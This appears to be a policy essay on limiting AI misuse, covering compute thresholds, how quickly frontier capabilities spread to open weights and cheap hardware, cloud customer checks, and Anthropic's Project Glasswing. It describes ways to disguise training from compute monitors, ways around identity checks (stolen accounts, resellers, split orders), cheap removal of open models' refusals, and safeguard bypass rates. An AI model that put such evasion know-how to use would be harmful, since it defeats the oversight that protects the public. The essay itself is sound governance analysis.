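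A moving threshold makes sense for a regulator with a small staff, or for one that worries about which company is ahead. It works poorly against misuse. Once ten better models have appeared, the threshold would no longer cover a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, even though that model is no safer than before.

American legislators have instead added a revenue test. New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue indicates which companies can afford elaborate precautions, but a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less useful to a criminal. The revenue test also applies on top of the compute threshold, so fewer companies have the fuller duties. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology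 must recommend whether to update these definitions.

Other proposals would measure something other than training compute. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would identify high-impact capabilities by combining a model's scores on a range of tests. This could catch a small, dangerous model, though perhaps only after its weights were public. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* would look at how widely people use a model. That is a sensible way to find biases that affect millions of people, but a poor way to detect misuse by a handful of terrorists, who would hardly change the number of users.

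## How fast do capable models reach cheap hardware?

Small groups may later be able to build or run a model that only a large company can build or run today. How much later depends on three delays. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. It usually takes longer for a model of the same quality to fit on a single gaming graphics card. Training such a model from scratch on a small budget becomes possible later still, probably after years.

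The two shorter delays end only when someone publishes weights. Training gets cheaper even if nobody does, as long as better methods keep spreading.

### From closed models to open weights

In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

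For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored about 152, close to the 153 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose Pro version scored 159.

Four months may be an underestimate. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch had not updated its general estimate by late November, but it had published two narrower ones, listed in its *Open-weight models*. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

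Britain's AISI also measured hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

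These comparisons don't predict how soon open models will match the latest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 matched only earlier models.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what an attacker would get. The analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3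 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which customers pay to use closed models. Open models may therefore have become much more useful even though their lag in test scores has not shrunk.

### From the frontier to one graphics card

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which would fill the memory of 13 H100s. Someone with a single gaming card has to use a smaller model.

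In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that cost less than $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. On one widely used index, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model small enough for the card, scored 53 less than eight months later. Qwen3 30B still trailed o1 on a set of difficult science questions, 71 percent to 75 percent. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

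Later evidence fits the same range. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind that index, reported in April 2026 that two open models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5 eight months after OpenAI released it. Each of the two fits on one H100.

These models fit on cheaper hardware after *quantization*, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits and losing some accuracy. At 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the file for a slightly newer model of that size, Qwen3.6 27B, was about 15 gigabytes in May. That fits in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. The compressed model scored within a point of a model whose file was more than five times as large. Puri's finding that the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year is further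 evidence that capable models are reaching cheaper hardware.

The small models are worse than GPT-5 in some ways. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on tasks that require a model to act on its own, against 46 for GPT-5 at its medium setting, but it scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes invented ones. This weakness probably matters less for hacking, where a program either works or fails and the model can try again, than for weapons advice, where an amateur may not recognize a wrong answer.

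People who rent hardware or pay for each request also benefit from falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. That price is the full cost of running the test, so it includes the added cost when models reason at greater length.

### From a costly training run to a cheap one

Suppose a capability takes *C*₀ FLOP to train today, and better methods and data divide that requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years it has fallen to *C*₀/*g*^*t*. Setting this equal to a smaller budget, *C*₁, and solving for *t* gives

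*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln(*g*).

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports estimates of *g* from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. A fall from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP would take ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years, at the low estimate and ln(1,000)/ln(60), or about 1.7 years, at the high one.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP |
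|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

A hundred H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform 10^23 operations in about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $140,000, which a criminal group or a small company could afford. One H100 performs 10^21 operations in the same time. These budgets exclude failed attempts, data and skilled staff, so they are minimums.

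The estimates of *g* differ so much partly because researchers have measured different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training. Scher measured *catch-up*, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the score is achievable and can train on the leading model's answers. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Catch-up is also the more relevant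 measure for misuse, since a misuser rarely needs to be the first to have a capability.

Estimates can vary widely even within one dataset. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold a year at another. The weighted average was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60, but the median was 16. The 30,000-fold estimate starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model at the same level that had used far less, a difference that a week of improvement in training methods can't plausibly explain. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another large model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

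The underlying problem is a shortage of data. Companies seldom publish the training compute of closed models, and tests become too easy before anyone can track progress on them for long. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their margins of error are included. Longer reasoning also complicates the comparison because it raises newer models' scores but not their training compute.

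The specialists' best guesses are closer together. Ho estimates that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher's estimate is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. A critic of Scher's method still forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold within a year. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggests an even faster pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, and did better. If that pace lasted a year, the fall would be about 40-fold.

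The formula may still overestimate what very small budgets can achieve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If savings grow with the size of the run, a group with a hundred chips gains less from a new method than a company with a hundred thousand, and progress for small models has been much slower than the usual estimates imply. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers extrapolated from them across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the recent progress.

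A government could try to slow this progress by limiting researchers' compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models. A team with eight H100s could have developed about half of them. This estimate counts only the compute used in published experiments, so it leaves out earlier failed attempts and anything closed companies keep secret. The compute behind the more demanding improvements has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit might slow research more in the future. On present evidence, though, restricting chips would not stop training from getting cheaper.

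### Why a release is almost impossible to reverse

An outsider doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap if someone else trains the model and releases or leaks the weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. A government that wants to prevent training can monitor a limited number of large data centers, but to prevent use of the finished model, it would have to find and monitor every small cluster that could hold a copy.

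Barnett rates the release of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only difficult. Thousands of people may download public weights within days. If only a few people have received the weights, the police might intervene in time, but they could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. Deletion is hard to verify even when the developer has not released the model, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips.

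Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop such training before it happens. In the system he describes, they would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes training more efficient. These measures go much further than the existing thresholds in Europe, California and New York.

The cap would have to keep falling as methods improved. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a dangerous capability today, the cap would have to fall to 10^23 in two to six years to keep blocking it, and would by then cover much ordinary research. Advances in distributed training, which spreads a single run across separate sites, could also let developers train large models without one big, conspicuous cluster.

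Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could speed up AI research and so lead to systems nobody can control. Even if that risk is small, training a model still takes much more compute than running it, and an obedient model is just as easy to copy. But the case for banning training is weaker if alignment is easy, because safeguards and secure weights could then prevent much of the harm without a ban, at least until outsiders could afford to train an equivalent model.

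### Do new dangers still appear first where compute is largest?

Cheaper training helps leading developers as well as latecomers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the richest developer, can train a better model on the same budget.

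Suppose a large company can spend 10^26 FLOP and a small group 10^23. If methods become ten times more efficient, the group can do what used to take 10^24 and the company can do what used to take 10^27, so the company keeps its thousandfold advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, even while older capabilities spread. This gives regulators a reason to keep watching the largest developers. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect controls built into chips to cover the most powerful models, which they think are likely to pose the greatest risk to international security, though they accept that malicious actors could probably still find small amounts of unregistered compute.

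The company stays ahead at any rate of progress, but faster progress shortens its head start. With fixed budgets, the small group reaches the company's present level after 6.3 years if *g* is 3 and after 1.7 years if *g* is 60.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that closed models come first. The most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have always been closed, including the two behind the jumps in April. Chinese open-weight models have followed within months, using surprisingly little compute. The table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and, where available, Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

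| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 152 |
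| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Closed | No estimate | 159 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it with about a tenth of the compute. It roughly equaled Grok 4 with between a thirtieth and a ninetieth of the compute, depending on whether one uses Ord's or Epoch's figures for Grok 4. The margins of error on the scores are too wide to rank the three models with confidence. Grok 4 also shows that a company can use far more compute than its rivals without gaining a clear lead.

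So the performance effect describes the best-funded companies as a group better than it describes any single training run. It is also hard to tell how much of their lead comes from compute, because the same companies employ many of the best researchers and keep their methods secret. If Chinese developers narrowed the gap mainly through distillation, they would stay behind, since distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Ho notes that distillation probably doesn't explain all of their progress.

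In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, though months behind the best closed models at hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates. A government watching the largest developers might have learned some months earlier that such attacks were coming, but it could not have recalled the model.

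## What can checks on cloud customers stop?

A government that can't recall a published model can still try to control the chips people run it on, and rented chips are the easiest to control. Most AI systems, especially large ones, run in cloud companies' data centers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on what to do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, points out that these companies could detect a harmful system, work out who started it and shut it down, even if the model is open. To do that, they need to know who their customers are and have some idea of what the machines are doing.

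### How a customer check works

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips, an idea Microsoft had already put forward. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what the providers could technically do. A full check would run roughly like this:

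1. **Identify the renter.** The provider establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it says it wants the chips for.
2. **Measure use.** The provider adds up the customer's *chip-hours* (one chip running for one hour), which it already records for billing.
3. **Flag large workloads.** The provider looks more closely when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, or when the machines behave as they would in a big training run.
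4. **Report.** The provider tells the government about high-risk customers and keeps records for investigators to use after an incident.
5. **Suspend.** The provider closes the account or cuts off its chips.

The ability to cut off a customer is the main advantage of cloud checks over export controls. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, argues that a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country, while a cloud company can end a customer's access at any moment. It therefore opposes a blanket ban on renting to China, and instead recommends that providers refuse large amounts of compute to specific organizations on a US blacklist and keep monitoring everyone else.

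Both researchers wanted the check to apply only to very large users, and supported 10^26 operations as the initial threshold. Reaching it would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few customers spend that much, so the scheme would cost little to run and would not affect ordinary businesses. But removing an open model's refusals takes only a little over one chip-hour, by the earlier estimate.

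### What a provider can and can't see

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can use bills and basic technical data to learn how much compute a customer has used and broadly what kind of work it was for, such as training or inference. The provider can't learn what data a model is training on, or whether the customer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, without looking at the customer's code or data.

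Software can recognize AI training by its physical traces. Training keeps chips busy and power use high for long periods, and it moves data between chips in characteristic ways. Ansari reports that programs trained on records from an MIT computing center identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Ansari also cites a June 2025 RAND study, which used game theory to model how monitors and evaders respond to each other, for another clue. Neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add up the results, so these steps make up an unusually large share of a chip's instructions. The RAND study recommends combining such detection with customer checks, which can reveal a user's identity and intentions at any level of compute.

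Those accuracy figures came from customers who weren't trying to hide what they were doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether disguised training could be detected in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of the readings reveals the customer's data or model. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a program to distinguish training from other work. Over five rounds, they alternated between improving the disguises and improving the detector. The disguises included slowing the chips down, mixing training with other work, and making it resemble cryptocurrency mining.

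The final detector was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. Against types of disguise it had never seen, its average accuracy was above 90 percent, though accuracy on the hardest fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Training is difficult to disguise because adjusting the weights takes extra arithmetic, which uses energy. The largest machine tested had only eight data-center chips, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how it would perform on a cluster of thousands.

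The bigger problem in catching misuse is that the detector is designed to identify training. A gang that sends phishing emails or breaks into networks usually runs a model that is already trained, so the readings can at best show that its chips are doing inference. A company using the same model to answer customers' questions would produce much the same readings.

The provider would have to look at the content to tell the gang from the company, and often it can't. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data in a sealed part of the hardware even while the chip works on it (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). If the customer holds the keys, the provider can't read the data. Lu argues that a US law could probably require providers to report objective measures such as processing power and training time. But forcing them to open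 encrypted data might count as an unconstitutional search, and making them build the tools to do so might violate their freedom of speech.

### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule

The United States came close to adopting a general check on foreign cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment method, phone number and IP addresses. Lu points out that the draft didn't explain how to determine whether a model had such abilities. A provider can't tell that from a customer's billing records.

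The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also drew on an order from Trump's first term, but by May 2026 the Commerce Department had not put a general check on cloud customers into effect. That month, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) described cloud access as unregulated. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If the department issued rules under it, providers would have to verify that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed.

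Without such a rule, Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University used restricted chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

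A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center that was already above the threshold has 90 days to get a license to continue the service.

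A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Tencent's deal would be about 20 times the limit even if its chips were no faster than H100s, and INF Tech's would be three times the limit. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could repeat the estimated training run of Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months, so the rule still leaves room for a fairly capable model. The rule counts data centers together if they operate as a unified whole. A company might stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected ones, but training one large model across them would be harder.

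The rule screens customers by where they have their headquarters, and almost never by what they want the chips for. The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule therefore covers a hospital group in Shanghai that wants 1,000 chips for medical research, but not a fraud ring with its headquarters in Malta. It also applies only to data centers outside the United States.

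That makes sense for the rule's stated purpose, which is to stop hostile countries' companies from training advanced models on American technology. Some of that training could lead to misuse, for instance if a company passed a model to its country's military. But even perfect enforcement wouldn't make the rule a general check on dangerous customers. The rule also gives officials discretion over who gets a license, which they could use for political ends.

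Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and those records could help uncover front companies. But they only have to establish nationality, whereas Heim and Egan had recommended restricting organizations of concern instead of whole countries. A list of organizations is more precise, but it works only against misusers the authorities have already identified.

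### Three misusers

Checks are most likely to stop a customer like a criminal group that wants to break into 10,000 well-defended companies on the same night. The group would need about 55,000 H100s for 15 hours, by the earlier rough estimate. To pass a check, it would need a convincing company, verifiable owners and a good explanation for wanting so many chips at once. If it split the order among many providers, they would have to share customer information to notice. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method that lets providers learn which large customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

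A provider that watched for frontier training by counting total chip-hours would miss even this attack. The 10,000 break-ins take about 840,000 chip-hours, only 1.2 percent of the 70 million needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. To notice them, the provider would have to count how many chips a customer uses *at once*. Biden's executive order did include a limit based on speed, but it was 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s by the 16-bit figure. The November 2026 rule has a far stricter limit of 760 chips, which would allow only about 140 of these break-ins at a time, but the rule applies to very few customers.

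If the group is willing to spread the attack over a year, it needs fewer than 100 chips, which together cost about $200 an hour. Many start-ups rent that many. A check on every customer renting that many could still make the group reveal an identity or pay someone to lend one, and would leave a trail for the police, but it would be much less likely to prevent the attack.

A misuser can get around an identity check by stealing an account or buying access from an illegal reseller, because someone else has already passed the check. The provider may notice if a small retailer's account is suddenly used from another country to run dozens of AI chips. But an attacker who keeps to the account's normal pattern may go unnoticed until the real owner sees the bill. Rules for resellers would also help, and Biden's order called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

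In the fall 2026 attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described, the resold access was often to a commercial model rather than a rented machine. Checks on cloud customers do almost nothing to stop this, because the cloud company's customer is the AI company, which gives its true identity.

The last misuser runs an open model at home, so no provider can identify the user, measure the work or cut it off. Ansari notes that cloud controls cannot reach hardware on the user's own premises, and Rahman and Tajdari observe that monitoring proposals generally leave out consumer chips. Ten old V100s are enough for any of the small campaigns that Puri studied, and one gaming card can run a model at about the level of GPT-5. A person might rent chips to remove the model's refusals, but the job would take only one or two chip-hours and look like a student project.

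So customer checks are most useful against people who need a lot of hardware quickly and can't afford to own it.

### Checks by the companies that run the models

AI companies can also check their own users, and they have much better information than cloud providers do. A company that runs a closed model can read every request and the model's answer, and it can compare what users ask for with who they say they are.

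| | Cloud company that rents out chips | AI company that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can measure | Chip-hours, power use, type of work | Number and length of requests |
| What it knows about purpose | The customer's own statement | The text of requests and answers |
| How it can respond | Suspend the account or limit its chips | Refuse one request, offer a weaker model or close the account |
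| Who can avoid it | Anyone with their own hardware | Anyone with a good enough open model |

The range of responses matters because many requests are ambiguous. A security specialist and a criminal may both ask for software that finds weaknesses in a network. Under a *trusted-access program*, an AI company verifies a user's identity and work before giving them a model with fewer restrictions. Everyone else gets a version that refuses the riskiest requests. The company can then help defenders without giving every anonymous customer the same tool, and it can withdraw a trusted user's access to the less restricted model if they behave suspiciously.

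Easy alignment makes this approach more effective because refusals are more reliable and vetting determines who can get past them. An obedient model still can't verify a user's story on its own, so identity checks remain useful. Cloud checks benefit less from easy alignment, because someone who rents bare chips to misuse AI brings their own model and decides what it refuses.

In practice the protection is incomplete. Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* rates the safeguards on hosted models as only "modestly effective". Companies also have trouble keeping out determined customers. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting answers from Anthropic's models to train a competing one. If the accusation is right, MiniMax used a closed model systematically and on a large scale despite Anthropic's controls. But MiniMax had the staff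 and money of an AI company, which most criminals lack.

Model companies also decide how strictly to check their customers. A stricter check drives away customers, and the laws in California and New York don't require any particular check. A law requiring cloud providers to check customers would at least give every provider the same minimum duties.

### What bank checks suggest

Banks have checked their customers for decades, with discouraging results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that investigators followed up only about a tenth of the suspicious-transaction reports they received. The researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that complying with anti-money-laundering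 rules cost more than 100 times as much as authorities recovered from criminals.

These numbers don't measure deterrence. Some criminals presumably never try to use a bank, or launder less because laundering has become more expensive. The police may also have failed to follow up some valid reports because they lacked staff. Still, the figures suggest that a government can make every bank identify its customers and intercept very little criminal money.

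Cloud checks could also produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 involve training, and uses Rahman and Tajdari's detector on all of them. The detector would correctly flag 989 training runs, but it would also flag about 3,030 jobs that involve no training. Three quarters of the alerts would be wrong, and nearly all of the real training runs would be legal. The provider could avoid most of this by checking only very large jobs, but it would then ignore small ones.

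At that scale, the comparison with banking is too pessimistic. A bank has to screen millions of people making ordinary payments, whereas the customers Heim and colleagues have in mind run workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. These customers are few enough that a provider could assign staff to investigate each one. If a government lowered the threshold to catch a gang with 100 chips, the costs and errors would be closer to those in banking.

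In other respects, the comparison with banks makes cloud checks look too effective. Laundered money has to pass through accounts, so the payments can be evidence of the crime, while a count of chip-hours doesn't show what a model wrote. Banks also work under internationally coordinated standards, which cloud companies lack. Heim and colleagues think their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because customers could otherwise move to a country with laxer rules. Finally, a launderer who avoids banks must find another way to move and spend the money, which gets harder as the sums grow, but someone with an open model and a suitable computer can misuse the model without a cloud company.

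## What does a delay in the spread of capable models buy?

Once someone has published the weights of a capable model, training thresholds and customer checks can't restrict access to its abilities again. Compute rules can still serve a more modest purpose, because new capabilities tend to appear first at a few companies with very large data centers. A government that watches those companies can learn what criminals will be able to do some months later, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

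Lennart Heim, who co-wrote many of the main proposals for compute governance, regarded it as temporary in 2023. He expected more efficient training to eventually put dangerous models within reach of small groups, with controls on chips delaying this by some years. Society would then have to rely on the better models that governments and large companies could still afford. This might mean AI systems that fight off attacks too quickly for people to follow. Heim didn't find this comforting, but thought it might be the best option available.

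### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner named this period of warning the *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

Toner argues that a regulator can follow the frontier by watching the largest clusters, but that policies against misuse usually aim at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, which takes less compute to reach over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment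 Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* adds that even real nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and was enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, but supports limited delays, such as keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because defenders can start earlier. The strategy could still fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

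*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Heim also co-wrote, describes what defenders might do with the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Some measures help to *avoid* harmful use, others *defend* against it, and others *remedy* the damage. For a hospital that fears a cyberattack, the first might be prosecuting the gangs that attack hospitals, the second fixing its software, and the third keeping backups and a plan for treating patients without computers. None of these measures requires knowing who has the model.

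### Project Glasswing

The largest test of the idea so far began in April 2026. Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks almost entirely by itself, and it decided not to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations would use the model to secure important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and health care, from more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total to roughly 200.

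The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic benefits from reporting impressive numbers, but outsiders have checked some of them. The company also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. They judged 91 percent to be real and 62 percent to deserve the rating.

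Fixes came much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 30, the figures were 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If both counts cover the same kind of report, the patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but Anthropic added more than six reports for every patch it confirmed between those dates. The true number of patches is probably higher, since projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Counts also differ by method. In September, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

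### How long the head start lasted

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Any customer, within OpenAI's safeguards |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Anyone with enough hardware |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough hardware |

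The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AISI found GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. So Anthropic's partners had sole use of this level of capability for only about two weeks. But the public version has safeguards against hacking, so a criminal could not simply use all the capabilities AISI measured.

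For models without effective safeguards, the buffer lasted five to seven months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in the open. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

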